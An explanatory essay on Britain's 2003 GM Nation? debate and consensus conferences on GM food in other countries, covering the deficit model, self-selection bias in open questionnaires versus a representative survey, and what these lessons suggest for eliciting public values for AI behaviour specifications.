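# What public deliberation on genetically modified crops teaches about eliciting public values for AI

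## What were the public debates on GM crops, and why are they compared with AI?

From the late 1980s, governments in Europe and elsewhere invited members of the public to discuss genetically modified (GM) crops and say whether farmers should grow them, and on what terms. In some of these exercises, a dozen or so citizens questioned experts for a few days and wrote a report. The largest in Britain, a six-week debate in 2003 called GM Nation?, was open to anyone. Social scientists studied several of the exercises closely, and their evaluations are an unusually full record of what can go wrong when an institution asks the public about a new technology. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the public how their models should behave. Scientists and politicians have been comparing the two technologies since the 1980s.

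### How GM crops became controversial

A GM crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have changed by genetic engineering, typically by inserting a gene from another species. Many early GM crops tolerated a weedkiller, so a farmer could spray a whole field of GM soya with a product such as Monsanto's Roundup and kill every plant except the crop. Farmers in the United States, Canada, Argentina and China took up the seeds quickly. The Independent reported that the area planted commercially worldwide grew from 2.8 million hectares in 1996 to 12.8 million a year later.

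British shoppers did not object to GM food at first. Two supermarket chains sold GM tomato purée from 1995 to 1997 without incident, according to The Conversation's *GM foods*, an article hostile to the later campaign. The introduction of GM soya went differently. The first shipments containing GM beans arrived from America in 1996 with little publicity. Within months, up to 60 per cent of processed food on British shelves may have contained some, according to an estimate in *Are our hands tied?*, an article in the campaigning magazine The Ecologist. Shoppers could choose not to buy the purée, but they could not easily avoid an ingredient that labels did not mention. European Union rules made GM labelling compulsory only in 2004.

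The timing was also bad. In March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, British ministers conceded that BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or "mad cow disease") had probably passed to people. The public then heard assurances about GM soya. "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry," a North London woman said that year, in a remark that opens the Sentience Institute's history of the controversy.

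In 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a protein scientist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen, announced on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats and weakened their immune systems. He had not published the experiment. The institute suspended him, seized his data and barred him from speaking in public. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, criticised the design of the study, and *The Lancet* published part of it in 1999 after five of six reviewers approved it. Newspaper readers could see scientists disagreeing about safety and an employer silencing one of them.

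The supermarket chain Iceland banned GM ingredients from its own brands in 1998, and the other chains followed (Wallace 2017, *Actions against GMO in United Kingdom*, an account from the campaigners' side). The government agreed with the industry to delay commercial planting and began farm-scale trials of how GM crops affect farmland wildlife. Activists tore up the trial crops, and in 1999 police arrested Lord Melchett, the head of Greenpeace in Britain, over the destruction of one field.

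People who took part still disagree about why all this happened. The usual explanation is BSE, but Melchett told Reuters Events that this is too Anglo-centric. He said that unease about industrial food had been building for a decade and that people rejected GM. *GM foods* blames pressure groups in search of a new cause. Shoppers kept buying the GM tomato purée after the BSE announcement, which they would hardly have done if BSE alone had turned them against GM food or if they had rejected the technology outright. It is more likely that several causes combined: people minded having no choice and distrusted whoever was reassuring them, and campaigners gave those feelings a target.

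### From informing the public to consulting it

Scientists and officials first responded by explaining the science. In 1998 the Scottish Crop Research Institute (SCRI) wrote that the best answer to fears of "superweeds" was to point out how well scientists understood the technology, and it cited about 25,000 field trials. Such replies reflect what social scientists call the deficit model, the view that people oppose a technology because they don't know the facts, and that the remedy is therefore more and better information.

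Some survey evidence supported this view. In an account of the idea's origins, Gregory cites a survey in which over a third of respondents thought that the Sun circles the Earth and 46 per cent did not know whether DNA had to do with stars, rocks, computers or living things. In the 1990s more than 30 per cent of Europeans appeared to believe that only GM tomatoes contain genes.

The sociologist Brian Wynne, the best-known critic of the deficit model, does not dispute that the public is ignorant of the science, but he denies that this explains the opposition to GM crops. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, Wynne (2006) treats such ignorance as normal and says scientists share it outside their own fields. He argues that officials had turned the public question of whether Britain should have GM farming, and on what conditions, into a scientific question about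 whether the crops were safe. Anyone who objected on other grounds then seemed to have misunderstood the science. In a House of Lords debate, *Engineering Biology (Science and Technology Committee Report)*, Baroness Freeman (2025) listed those other grounds from 25 years of research: the motives of multinational companies, the industrialisation of farming, who would share in the benefits, and who would decide.

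By 2000 this criticism had reached Parliament. A House of Lords committee under Lord Jenkin published *Science and Society*, which diagnosed a "crisis of trust". Jenkin told the House that dialogue had to replace the one-way "public understanding of science", and that an apparently anti-science reaction might be a reaction to having other concerns shut out (Hansard, 2001). Wynne was one of the committee's two specialist advisers, so its agreement with him is not independent confirmation. But the report influenced the government, which accepted almost all of its 26 recommendations. The UK government's *Public Attitudes to Science 2008* (2008) still quoted the recommendation that direct dialogue should stop being "an optional add-on" to policy-making.

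Officials had practical reasons for the change too. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, list disruption, boycotts and further distrust among the consequences of deciding without public support. They also argue on principle that where the science is uncertain, experts rely partly on their own values, which have no better standing than anyone else's.

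The deficit model persisted after 2000, however. In the same Lords debate, Lord Winston, who chaired the parent committee, said that objections to science often shrink once someone explains the issues clearly, and that scientists needed to explain much more. Wynne argues that institutions publicly abandoned the old model and then rebuilt it by claiming that the public lacked trust, or an understanding that science cannot promise zero risk, or an appreciation of the benefits. In each version, the public is at fault and the institution has nothing to learn about itself.

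### Four ways of asking

In 2002 the British government agreed to hold a public debate on GM crops, as its advisory commission on agricultural biotechnology had recommended. The government could choose among several established formats for the debate.

An open meeting is the simplest format. Organisers book a hall, advertise, and let in whoever comes. People talk in groups or address the whole room, and somebody writes down the main points. It is cheap and nobody can complain of being excluded, but people with strong views are the most likely to attend.

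In a survey, researchers ask many people fixed questions, ideally using a random sample of the population. This can show how common an opinion is, but respondents have no time to learn or to argue, and they can answer only the questions the researchers thought to ask.

In a consensus conference, about 10 to 20 lay people read about an issue, choose their questions, put them to experts in public, and write a joint report. The Danish Board of Technology, a body that advised Denmark's parliament, made the format well known from the late 1980s.

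A citizens' jury is a similar group with a narrower task. Organisers give it a set question and call witnesses, and the jurors return a verdict or a list of recommendations. Both formats are mini-publics, small groups recruited to resemble the population. Fifteen people can come to understand herbicide tolerance quite well, but they are too few to show what share of the country would agree with them.

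### Nine criteria for judging an exercise

In 2000 Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer reviewed the academic literature on public participation and derived nine requirements for a successful exercise. *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2008) lists them. Five are "acceptance criteria", which concern whether participants would accept the exercise as fair: representativeness, independence, early involvement, influence and transparency. The other four are "process criteria", which concern how competently the organisers design and run the exercise.

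| Criterion | What it requires | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Participants are a broadly representative sample of the affected public | Organisers draw names from the electoral roll and balance them by age and region |
| Independence | The organisers run the process without bias | A seed company may help to pay for a jury but does not pick the witnesses |
| Early involvement | The public comes in as soon as value judgments matter | Residents discuss whether the town wants a bypass before engineers draw the route |
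| Influence | The result has a genuine impact on policy | A ministry adds a labelling rule because a panel asked for one |
| Transparency | Outsiders can see what is going on and how decisions come about | The sponsor publishes each recommendation with its reply alongside |
| Resource accessibility | Participants have what they need to do the job | Jurors get a day to read and can call a soil scientist to explain a study |
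| Task definition | The nature and scope of the task are clear | Participants know from the start whether they are to discuss one crop or all of farming |
| Structured decision making | The exercise has a visible method for reaching its conclusions | A facilitator lists the options and records the reasons for and against each |
| Cost effectiveness | The procedure is in some sense worth its cost | A council does not hold a week-long jury on a matter that a short questionnaire would settle |

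The criteria can conflict. The earlier an organiser involves people, the less there is to tell them and the harder it is to define their task. The list also has a gap, because "task definition" covers only whether the question is clear, and a clear question can still be the wrong one or leave out what people most want to discuss.

When Rowe and colleagues applied the framework to GM Nation?, they dropped cost effectiveness, which participants could hardly assess, and used questionnaires to ask them about the other eight criteria. They concluded in their 2008 paper that the criteria have some validity but do not cover everything that should count in judging such an exercise. Influence is especially hard to measure with questionnaires, because participants answering at the end of a meeting can only guess what ministers will do months later.

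Such testing is rare. Many sponsors treat engagement as an end in itself, so they count holding the event as success. Rowe and colleagues found little empirical evidence for the benefits that advocates of engagement expect, such as better decisions and greater trust. In a 2021 review for the British government, *The use of public engagement for technological innovation*, d'Angelo, Deshpande and colleagues still found few formal evaluations. One of their cases, a citizens' jury on the ethics of AI that the AI company DeepMind ran with the Royal Society of Arts, had not been formally assessed.

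### What there is to decide about an AI model

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing. At that stage it can continue a conversation in almost any manner, helpful or abusive. Its developers then train it further towards the behaviour they want. Several developers describe that behaviour in a document called a behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude.

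Developers can have people or models write sample conversations that follow the document, then train the new model to imitate them. They can also have the model produce two answers to the same request and ask a grader, either a person or another model, to consult the document and choose the answer that fits it better. Training on many of these comparisons makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Some developers also train the model on the document's text so that it can reason from the rules in new cases. These methods influence the model's habits, but it can still depart from the document.

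Someone has to choose the sentences in the document. Suppose a user asks how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous. A nurse, a worried parent and a person thinking of suicide might all type the same words. The model can give the figure, give it with a helpline number, ask why the user wants to know, or refuse, and each policy helps some of these people but is worse for others. Medical knowledge can inform the choice but can't settle it. If a company leaves the case out of the document, the graders will still prefer some answers by their own judgment, and the model will learn their preferences. The same is true of questions about abortion, religion, or how frank to be with a teenager. The main argument for asking the public, as some companies have begun to do, is that these are value judgments and a few companies make them for very large numbers of users.

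### Who has compared GM with AI, and to what end

The comparison is older than the GM controversy. According to Niskanen Center's *Parallel Fears Driving Perceptions of AI and Genomics*, Edward Dickson wrote in *AI Magazine* in 1984 that the young AI industry could learn from the commercialisation of genetic engineering, and he already had a public backlash in mind. The abstract of *Genetically Modified Organisms*, an article on AI governance, spends several sentences describing a technology that could be either genetic modification or AI. It comes mostly from American companies, most scientists consider it safe, and science fiction has long cast it as a menace.

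In Britain, the comparison with GM became a common warning about AI. In September 2018 the physicist Jim Al-Khalili, then incoming president of the British Science Association, said there was "a real danger of a public backlash against AI", perhaps like the one over GM (Laursen 2018, *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash*). Part of his worry was that if the public lost interest, politicians would too, regulation would come late, and public services would not get the full use of the technology. City AM's *Top scientist warns that artificial intelligence could suffer a ‘backlash’* quotes these remarks at more length.

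Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, was blunter in July 2023. An MP asked what she meant when she hoped that the coming international summit on AI would discuss "public acceptability". "Do you remember what happened with GM crops?" she replied. "Let's not do that again." In the same transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The work of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser* (2023), another member, Stephen Metcalfe, said he wanted the public to have an active role. He immediately added that people do not trust what they do not understand and that their distrust could damage the economic benefit. His explanation of distrust shows that the deficit model was still in use 23 years after *Science and Society*.

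Others draw a different lesson. Stilgoe (2023) goes back to 1975, when geneticists met at Asilomar in California to write safety rules for their own research, and repeats the charge that they were making public policy in private. AI researchers copied the format in 2017, and he calls the results weak. The historian Michael John Gorman prefers the example of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city itself debated in 1976 whether to allow such experiments. *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer* (2026), from MIT's STS program, describes his case for using that debate as a blueprint for AI. These writers think the problem is who decides, which calming the public would not solve. *Go Mobilize*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the campaign against GM crops as a model rather than a warning, and discusses what protesters who want a pause in AI development can learn from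 its success.

In April 2025 Freeman told the Lords that science communicators still hold up the GM debates as "a model to avoid". She said that people who sense someone is trying to persuade them quite sensibly stop trusting that person to be even-handed with the evidence. She was speaking about engineering biology, but her point is also relevant to AI.

Her remark separates two aims that people tend to confuse when they talk about backlash. A sponsor may consult the public to win acceptance for something it already intends to do. It will then judge success by whether opposition falls, and it has good reason to consult late and emphasize the benefits. Or it may want to find out what people value. It must then be ready for an unwelcome answer, and the evidence of success is that the consultation changed a decision. Wynne thinks that British policy after 2000 mostly aimed to win acceptance.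 The government's 2004 science strategy gave public engagement a whole chapter and named public confidence as a goal.

With GM crops, the two aims could at least centre on one question, whether to allow commercial planting. A behaviour specification contains many separate choices, and people's general support for AI doesn't determine any of them. A company could poll its users and find that most approve of the specification it has already written, but still not know what they would want the model to tell the person asking about paracetamol.

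## Who took part in Britain's GM debate, and did they speak for the country?

About 20,000 people went to the meetings of GM Nation? in the summer of 2003, and almost 37,000 sent in questionnaires, most of them hostile to GM crops. Over the following weeks, interviewers put many of the same questions to a cross-section of the British public and got more divided answers. Participants in the debate shared most of the public's worries about GM crops but were far less willing to see any good in the crops.

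### How the debate came about

The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission (AEBC), an advisory body whose members came from different sides of the argument, proposed the debate. In 2001 it studied the row over the farm-scale trials and concluded that policy should "expose, respect and embrace the differences of view which exist". Rowe and colleagues report that it called for an open process, with discussion meetings around the country, to decide whether farmers could grow the trial crops commercially.

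Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, promised in July 2002 to listen to the public. The government told the organisers to start from the public's own questions and to avoid, as far as possible, the polarised argument of previous years. It also set up a science review and an economic study to run alongside the debate, and kept the decision for itself. Beckett told the Commons in October 2003 that she would weigh the debate's findings together with those two studies and independent advice on the crop trials (Hansard, 2003).

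Hagan reported in *Public debate or PR stunt?* that eleven of the government's advisers called the debate's first budget of £250,000 "derisory" and warned that the exercise might look like public relations. The final budget was £500,000. Many people thought this was also too modest, though the government disagreed, according to the Open University course text *Achieving public dialogue*.

An independent Steering Board, which included supporters and opponents of GM crops, oversaw the debate. Malcolm Grant, who chaired the AEBC, also chaired the board. A government agency, the Central Office of Information, did most of the day-to-day work.

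In November 2002 the organisers held nine preparatory workshops of 16 to 20 people, each lasting about three hours. Eight were for members of the public who had taken no active part in the controversy, and the ninth was for people who had. The board wanted to hear how ordinary people talked about GM before it wrote any material for them, and it based the debate's questionnaire on what participants said.

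### Six weeks of meetings

The public part of the debate ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. People could take part in several ways:

| Part of the debate | Who could take part | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: national meetings with professional facilitators | Anyone | 6 meetings, about 1,000 people |
| Tier 2: meetings that councils or large organisations hosted | Anyone | About 40 meetings |
| Tier 3: local meetings, mostly the work of voluntary groups | Anyone | Over 600 meetings, by the contractors' estimate |
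| Website | Anyone | Over 24,000 visitors |
| Questionnaire, on paper or online | Anyone | 36,557 returned |
| Narrow-but-deep groups | People whom recruiters chose to reflect the population | 10 groups, 77 people |

At the larger meetings, people sat around tables and talked among themselves. Grant listened in on several conversations and recalls in an Open University recording that they showed him how inadequate normal debate is.

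The local meetings were harder to track. The estimate of more than 600 counts groups that said they intended to hold a meeting, and nobody confirmed how many did. At one stage the evaluators found the most up-to-date list of events on the website of a GM pressure group. The organisers never knew about many of the meetings, so what people said there could reach the final report only if they also filled in a questionnaire.

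The questionnaire therefore mattered more than the organisers may have intended. People could agree, disagree or say they were unsure about thirteen statements, such as that GM crops could provide cheaper food, and could answer two further questions in their own words. The Steering Board counted 36,557 returned forms in its analysis, which GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003) reprints. (The evaluators counted 36,553.) Only 23 per cent of those who returned a form had been to a meeting. Another 22 per cent had not even looked at the website or the booklet, and had presumably got the form from somebody they knew.

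The narrow-but-deep groups, by contrast, each met twice, two weeks apart. In between, members read the official material, looked for more on their own, and kept diaries of what they found and whom they talked to. The recruiters left out anyone who already knew a lot about the controversy or had taken part in it. Members filled in the same questionnaire as everyone else, at the start and again at the second meeting.

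### What the Steering Board concluded

The board published its report on 24 September 2003, about ten weeks after the debate closed. It concluded that people were generally uneasy about GM, and that their attitudes hardened the more they engaged with the subject. It found little support for early commercial growing and widespread mistrust of government and multinational companies. People wanted to know more and to see more research. The board also noted that developing countries had special interests in the technology, and that participants had welcomed the debate.

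Most of the numbers behind these conclusions came from the questionnaires. In a random sample of 2,045 written answers, 54 per cent of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in the United Kingdom. Another 18 per cent would accept them only if there was no risk of cross-contamination, and 2 per cent would accept them in any circumstances. Across all the questionnaires, 8 per cent of respondents were happy with the idea of eating GM food and 86 per cent were not.

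The board also checked who had replied. Respondents were fairly similar to the country's population in sex and age, though 54 per cent were women and under-35s were somewhat underrepresented. They were less representative by region. The South West of England has 8 per cent of the population but accounted for 22 per cent of the forms, while only 130 forms came from Northern Ireland.

Pollsters often correct such imbalances by giving more weight to under-represented groups. Here the average would still have been negative, because the board reported that every group was "broadly negative" on every GM issue. If the respondents differed from the country, it was in something the form did not cover, such as how much they cared.

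### The evaluators and their late instructions

The board had no money for an evaluation. Six social scientists, some of whom had been following the AEBC's work for 18 months, offered to do one for free, and the board made them its official evaluators in the autumn of 2002. They were among the few people who saw the exercise from the inside.

The evaluators sat in on eight of the nine workshops, all six national meetings, several Tier 2 meetings and two of the ten narrow-but-deep groups. The contractors kept them out of the workshop for people already active on GM because they thought it too delicate for an observer, so the evaluators worked from tapes of it. They gave participants a short questionnaire to fill in on the spot and a longer one to post back. They also interviewed board members, collected minutes, monitored newspapers and broadcasts, and commissioned the national survey.

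Rowe and colleagues judged the debate against three sets of criteria. One was the academic list of nine, which Rowe had helped to write, so it made sense not to rely on it alone. The evaluators drew another from participants' answers about what had been good and bad about the events. Many participants judged an event by whether they had learned anything, which is not among the nine criteria. They also complained that nearly everyone at the national meetings was against GM, so they couldn't have a proper argument with the other side.

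The remaining set, the board's own objectives, caused the most trouble. When the evaluators submitted their proposal, the board had not settled what the debate was for. It produced a list after some prompting, but the first workshop took place on 14 November 2002, before the evaluators had received the final version. The list had nine objectives and four "indicators" of success, and the indicators did not match the objectives. Nobody could measure whether the debate had been "innovative". Almost any debate would meet another objective, to provide a report to government. The evaluators could say something useful about only a few items on the list.

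One of the debate's objectives was to reach people at the grass roots "whose voice has not yet been heard", and another was to give the public widespread opportunities to register their views. Open meetings let people register their views but are poor at reaching those who have kept quiet. If the board had decided early which objective mattered more, it might have spent more of its half a million pounds recruiting people who would never have come on their own.

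The evaluators found that participants mostly enjoyed the workshops and national meetings and thought the organisers ran them fairly and competently. But there was too little time, and the participants were not especially representative and were more negative about GM food than the public as a whole. The evaluators called the board's treatment of its findings "over-hasty, under-resourced and methodologically worrying", and partly blamed the government's deadline. A larger budget would not have been enough by itself because, as Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues from the same team report, the organisers also lacked design knowledge and did not have the right expertise to hand.

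### What a survey of the whole public found

The polling company MORI carried out the survey for the University of East Anglia (UEA), and Ipsos' *GM Food* gives the results. Between 19 July and 12 September 2003, interviewers questioned 1,363 people aged 15 and over in their homes in England, Scotland and Wales. They began the day after the debate closed and finished before the board's report came out, so headlines about the report could not have affected the answers. The interviewers worked in 92 places and filled quotas for different kinds of people (slides of a talk by Pidgeon, 2004, in *Perceptions and Public Policy*), which is a common substitute for random sampling.

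When asked about GM food, 36 per cent of people opposed it, 13 per cent supported it, and 39 per cent neither supported nor opposed it. The rest had no view. Opponents outnumbered supporters by almost three to one but were well short of a majority.

The survey also reused statements from the debate's questionnaire, some slightly reworded, which allows a more direct comparison. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement, then the percentage who disagreed.

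| Statement | Debate questionnaires | UEA/MORI survey |
|---|---|---|
| We do not know enough about long-term effects on health | 93 / 5 | 85 / 4 |
| GM crops could contaminate other crops | 95 / 5 | 68 / 7 |
| GM crops could harm the environment | 91 / 7 | 63 / 10 |
| Profit drives the technology more than the public interest | 93 / 6 | 75 / 7 |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13 / 75 | 56 / 17 |
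| GM crops could provide cheaper food | 14 / 70 | 45 / 23 |
| GM crops could need fewer pesticides and fertilisers | 14 / 71 | 44 / 20 |
| GM crops could help British farmers to compete | 9 / 79 | 31 / 26 |
| Some non-food GM crops could have medical uses | 23 / 41 | 41 / 11 |

The questionnaires exaggerated the worry about risks that most of the public did have, and they got the balance of opinion on benefits wrong. On all five statements about benefits, more people in the survey saw a possible benefit than rejected it, while in the questionnaires more people rejected it.

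Some of the gap comes from the different answer options. MORI's survey let people answer "neither agree nor disagree", but the debate's questionnaire didn't, so people with weak opinions had to lean one way or choose "unsure". This can't explain the reversal, though. Among people who took a side, 77 per cent of those in the survey thought that GM crops could benefit developing countries, against 15 per cent of those who sent in questionnaires. The two groups differed little on harm to the environment, at 86 and 93 per cent respectively.

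Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) conclude in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* that the open responses were not fully representative of British opinion. They describe that opinion as fragmented, with much ambivalence as well as outright opposition. More than half the people in the survey saw both risks and possible benefits. A person can consistently worry about long-term health effects and hope for cheaper medicines, which makes her hard to count as simply for or against.

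Several of the board's other conclusions held up well. In the survey, 84 per cent of people needed more information to form a clear opinion. Only 19 per cent were confident that the government regulated GM food adequately, and 79 per cent wanted organisations separate from government to do it. And 77 per cent thought public debates of this kind would be fairly or very useful for other new technologies. But 71 per cent had never heard of GM Nation?, although the board had aimed to make the public widely aware of it. After an interviewer described the debate to them, 59 per cent thought it would make no difference because the government had already made up its mind. The New Statesman (2003) had gone further that June, writing that people would now be inclined to believe the opposite of whatever the government told them about GM.

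The figure of 36 per cent opposed is hard to interpret, because MORI had asked the same question in February 2003 and found 56 per cent opposed, then 46 per cent in June, during the debate. Support barely changed, and people who had been opposed seem to have moved to having no view. The debate can hardly have caused this, because so few people had heard of it. People may have answered the question differently in a long survey about risk than in a general poll on the environment. All three figures are far below the 86 per cent of questionnaire respondents who were unhappy about eating GM food.

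### How self-selection distorts a count

A simple calculation illustrates how a divided public can produce nearly unanimous responses on the forms, though it does not reconstruct what happened in 2003.

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 3,600 people, or 36 per cent, oppose GM food. Opponents care more about the issue, so 5 per cent of them send in a form, compared with 1 per cent of everyone else. The organisers would receive 180 forms from opponents and 64 from the other 6,400 people, so 36 per cent of the town would have sent 74 per cent of the forms.

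In general, if a share p of the population is opposed, and opponents are k times as likely to respond as everyone else, their expected share of the responses is

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

When p is 0.36, a k of 2 is enough to give a majority, at 53 per cent. A k of 5 gives 74 per cent and a k of 10 gives 85 per cent.

The formula includes neither the size of the town nor the overall response rate. If the organisers advertise more and everybody becomes twice as likely to respond, they receive 360 forms from opponents and 128 from others. That is twice as many forms, but the opponents' share is still 74 per cent, so the error is the same.

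Sampling error is the error that arises by chance when researchers question only some of a population. Unlike the error from self-selection, it shrinks as the sample grows. If 36 per cent of the country is opposed, about 19 out of 20 random samples of 1,363 people will give a figure within 2.5 percentage points of the truth. For samples of 77 people, the margin is about 11 points, so the result could easily be anywhere from 25 to 47 per cent. For 36,557 people, it is less than half a point, but if those people selected themselves as in the example, that margin surrounds 74 per cent instead of 36, so the result is very precise but 38 points too high. A random sample of two people would have a typical error of 34 points, which is slightly smaller.

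A fivefold difference in willingness to respond is less extreme than it may sound, because fewer than one British adult in a thousand returned a form. If one opponent in 600 had done so and one other adult in 3,000, the board would have received roughly the number of forms that it did, and 74 per cent of them would have come from opponents. This could have happened without an organised campaign. The journalist Michael McCarthy reported that the biotechnology industry had accused campaigners of orchestrating most of the forms, and that Grant rejected the accusation.

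The real figures allow a rough estimate of k. In the questionnaires, almost eleven people were unhappy about eating GM food for each person who was happy. In the survey, the ratio was 1.6 to one. If the two questions measured the same thing and taking part in the debate did not itself change many minds, unhappy people were between six and seven times as likely as happy people to send in a form.

The same calculation gives a different result for each statement in the table. People who denied that GM crops could help developing countries were about 19 times as likely to respond as people who accepted it. Concern about long-term health effects made almost no difference, because nearly everybody had it. People apparently joined the debate because they were convinced that GM crops had no worthwhile benefits, rather than out of worry as such. This also fits the board's own analysis, in which the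 respondents with no fixed position on GM were those who had been least involved in the debate.

The estimate would be too high if the debate had turned its participants against GM. The board found little sign of this. People who had attended meetings gave much the same answers as people who hadn't, and so did people who got the form from someone else. The board had hoped that this last group might be different, because they had not sought out the debate. But people tend to pass forms on to friends who think as they do, so the similarity is weak evidence that the respondents spoke for anyone else.

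### Could 77 people serve as a control?

The organisers had foreseen that people who came to meetings would be self-selected, so they set up the narrow-but-deep groups as a "control" to show whether a silent majority held different views. In its report, the board used the groups to argue that the general public was not "a completely different audience with different values and attitudes" from an activist minority.

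Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed this in a letter to *Nature* that autumn, "Flaws undermine results of UK biotech debate". They objected to treating the groups as a control, and so to the board's claim that the open debate had reflected wider opinion.

There are good reasons to share their doubt. A control group should differ from the main group only in the factor being tested. The 77 differed from the open participants in how they came to take part, as intended, but they had also been instructed to spend two weeks reading and talking about GM. If their final answers resembled those of the open participants, the two groups might have been alike all along, or the two weeks of study might have made them so. The recruiters had also excluded people who knew a lot about the controversy, who are part of the public too. And with so few people, a difference of ten points between the groups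 and the country could easily be chance. *Experiences in Engaging the Public on Biotechnology Advances and Regulation*, a later comparison of such exercises, describes the groups as methodologically imperfect.

According to the Open University's summary of their reply, the organisers defended the groups but played down the idea that the 77 had shown the open participants to be representative. They stressed instead the value of following how people's views changed. Robin Grove-White made a broader defence in his own letter to *Nature*, arguing that people should judge GM Nation? as an exercise in deliberation and not as research. This is reasonable up to a point, since a good public discussion doesn't have to be a good poll. But the board had published percentages, and readers were bound to take them as measurements.

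The organisers reported clear differences between the 77 and the open participants. The 77 tended to have no fixed position and expressed more doubt. They too opposed early commercial growing, but they wanted to delay it, whereas just over half of the open participants wanted to rule it out for good. The 77 were also more willing to accept that GM might bring benefits, such as new or cheaper medicines, and on this point they were closer to MORI's survey respondents than to the people who had sent in forms.

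Over the two weeks, members became more convinced of some benefits, notably the medical ones, but also more worried about the risks. They ended in what the organisers called "an almost total uncertainty" about the long-term effect on human health. The board summed this up as a hardening of attitudes, which is accurate about the risks but leaves out the growing belief in medical benefits. Friends of the Earth quoted the board's finding in its press release the same day.

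The result still fits poorly with the deficit model, which predicts that the extra information should have reassured these people. Much of it came from official material, and they had looked for the rest themselves. But this is only one small study, and it had no control group that filled in the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, without doing any reading in between. Such a group would have been easy to add. Without it, nobody can say how much of the change came from learning about GM and how much from that summer's news or from answering the same questions again.

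### How the figures travelled

The board did not present its questionnaires as an opinion poll, but other people soon did. The *Daily Mail*'s headline on 25 September 2003 was "9 out of 10 vote no to GM Crops". The BBC's report, as reprinted by GMWatch, put the share of people happy to eat GM food at only 2 per cent. The board's figure was 8 per cent, and the 2 per cent were those who would accept the growing of GM crops in any circumstances. *The politics of GM in the UK*, a Greenpeace document, described 86 per cent of people as "firmly opposing" the growing of GM crops in Britain, but that was the share who were unhappy about eating them. The share who had ruled out growing them for good was 54 per cent.

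In February 2004 an MP told the Commons that surveys showed less than 2 per cent "of the public" supporting GM in all circumstances. Hansard (2004) does not record which surveys, but the figure closely resembles the one from the debate's questionnaires. Even if it came from a representative sample, it would be a poor guide to public opinion, because few people support any technology in all circumstances and most of those who favour GM crops could name some condition.

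In May 2004 the Conservative MP John Redwood asked why ministers had ignored "the strong advice from the British public" that they were rushing. The minister, Elliot Morley, replied that the public response had shaped the government's, and that GM Nation? had never been a referendum (Hansard (2004)). Redwood had no more reason than the *Daily Mail* to treat the participants as the British public. But the advice he cited, that commercial growing was premature, was better supported than most of the claims people made from the debate. Both the open participants and the 77 recruits had come to that view, and MORI had not asked the rest of the country about it.

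## What did small panels of ordinary citizens conclude about GM crops?

The 77 people in Britain's narrow-but-deep groups wanted to delay GM crops rather than rule them out for good. Small panels in several other countries had reached similar views in the 1990s, mostly at consensus conferences. The panels in Denmark, France and Australia all wanted caution or tighter control of GM food, and none called for a permanent ban. Researchers who compared such panels found them more cautious than the people who governed the technology, though the reason is harder to establish.

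### How a Danish panel reached its conclusions

The Danish Board of Technology ran its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Marris and Joly (1999), in *Between Consensus and Citizens*, count 18 such conferences in Denmark and at least 19 in other countries by the end of 1999. Ten of those outside Denmark dealt with GM food and farming.

In March 1999 the board held a conference on GM food. GM products were becoming more common in Danish supermarkets, but the public remained sceptical. The board asked a panel to consider why and what to do about it.

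The panel had seven women and seven men. Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020), an entry in an online catalogue of public participation, describes them as a stratified random sample, drawn at random within groups such as age bands. Marris and Joly write that Danish panels usually consist of volunteers who answer newspaper advertisements. Both accounts can be right if the board drew its sample from the people who replied. The board paid for the conference from its own budget.

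Danish panels normally prepare over two weekends and choose their experts from a list that a management committee gives them. This panel called 13 experts, including four researchers, three officials, two environmental campaigners, the head of patents at a food-ingredients company, and representatives of consumers and organic farmers.

Only one of the panel's ten questions was mainly about whether GM food was safe to eat. Others were about who would control the market, what consumers stood to gain, who would pay for damage, and how much weight the authorities should give to ethics.

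The experts answered questions in front of an audience for two days. The panel then withdrew to write its report, which it presented on the last day. The Danish Board of Technology's *Documento finale della Conferenza di Consenso sui cibi geneticamente modificati* (1999), an Italian translation of the report, gives the panel's assessment and recommendations under each question, so a reader can follow much of the reasoning.

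For example, the panel asked whether GM food affected fertility or the immune system. After the hearing, it reported that the experts saw no such effect at present. It still wanted a wide safety margin and wanted each food to be decided on separately, because toxic effects and allergic reactions remained possible.

The panel thought producers should pay for any harm to health or the environment, but it recognized that it might be impossible to establish whose crop had caused the harm, so it proposed a levy on all producers to fund compensation. It also wanted approvals to expire after seven years at most and patents after five. It wanted labels to state whether a producer had used gene technology at all, even if the food itself contained no trace of it.

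The panel sided with the critics only in part. It saw no reason to question the independence of Denmark's approval procedure, and it accepted that companies could do some of their own checks as long as outsiders could inspect them. It thought hunger was mainly a problem of distribution, but said GM crops might eventually help and that developing countries should be able to use the patents free of charge. It found that GM food had so far offered shoppers few or no direct advantages, but did not rule out later ones.

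### Britain, France, Australia and Canada

| Conference | Panel | Organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1994 | 16 people of different ages and backgrounds, from all parts of the country | Science Museum and a public research council |
| France, 1998 | 15 people whom a marketing agency recruited | A parliamentary office, at the government's request |
| Denmark, 1999 | 14 people, from a stratified random sample | Danish Board of Technology |
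| Australia, 1999 | 14 randomly selected people | Australian Museum |

The British conference was the first on GM crops outside Denmark. Times Higher Education reported that the panel spent two weekends drawing up seven questions and then debated them with experts for three days in front of the public and the media. No GM food was on sale in British supermarkets at the time, so the panel was discussing a technology that few people had encountered.

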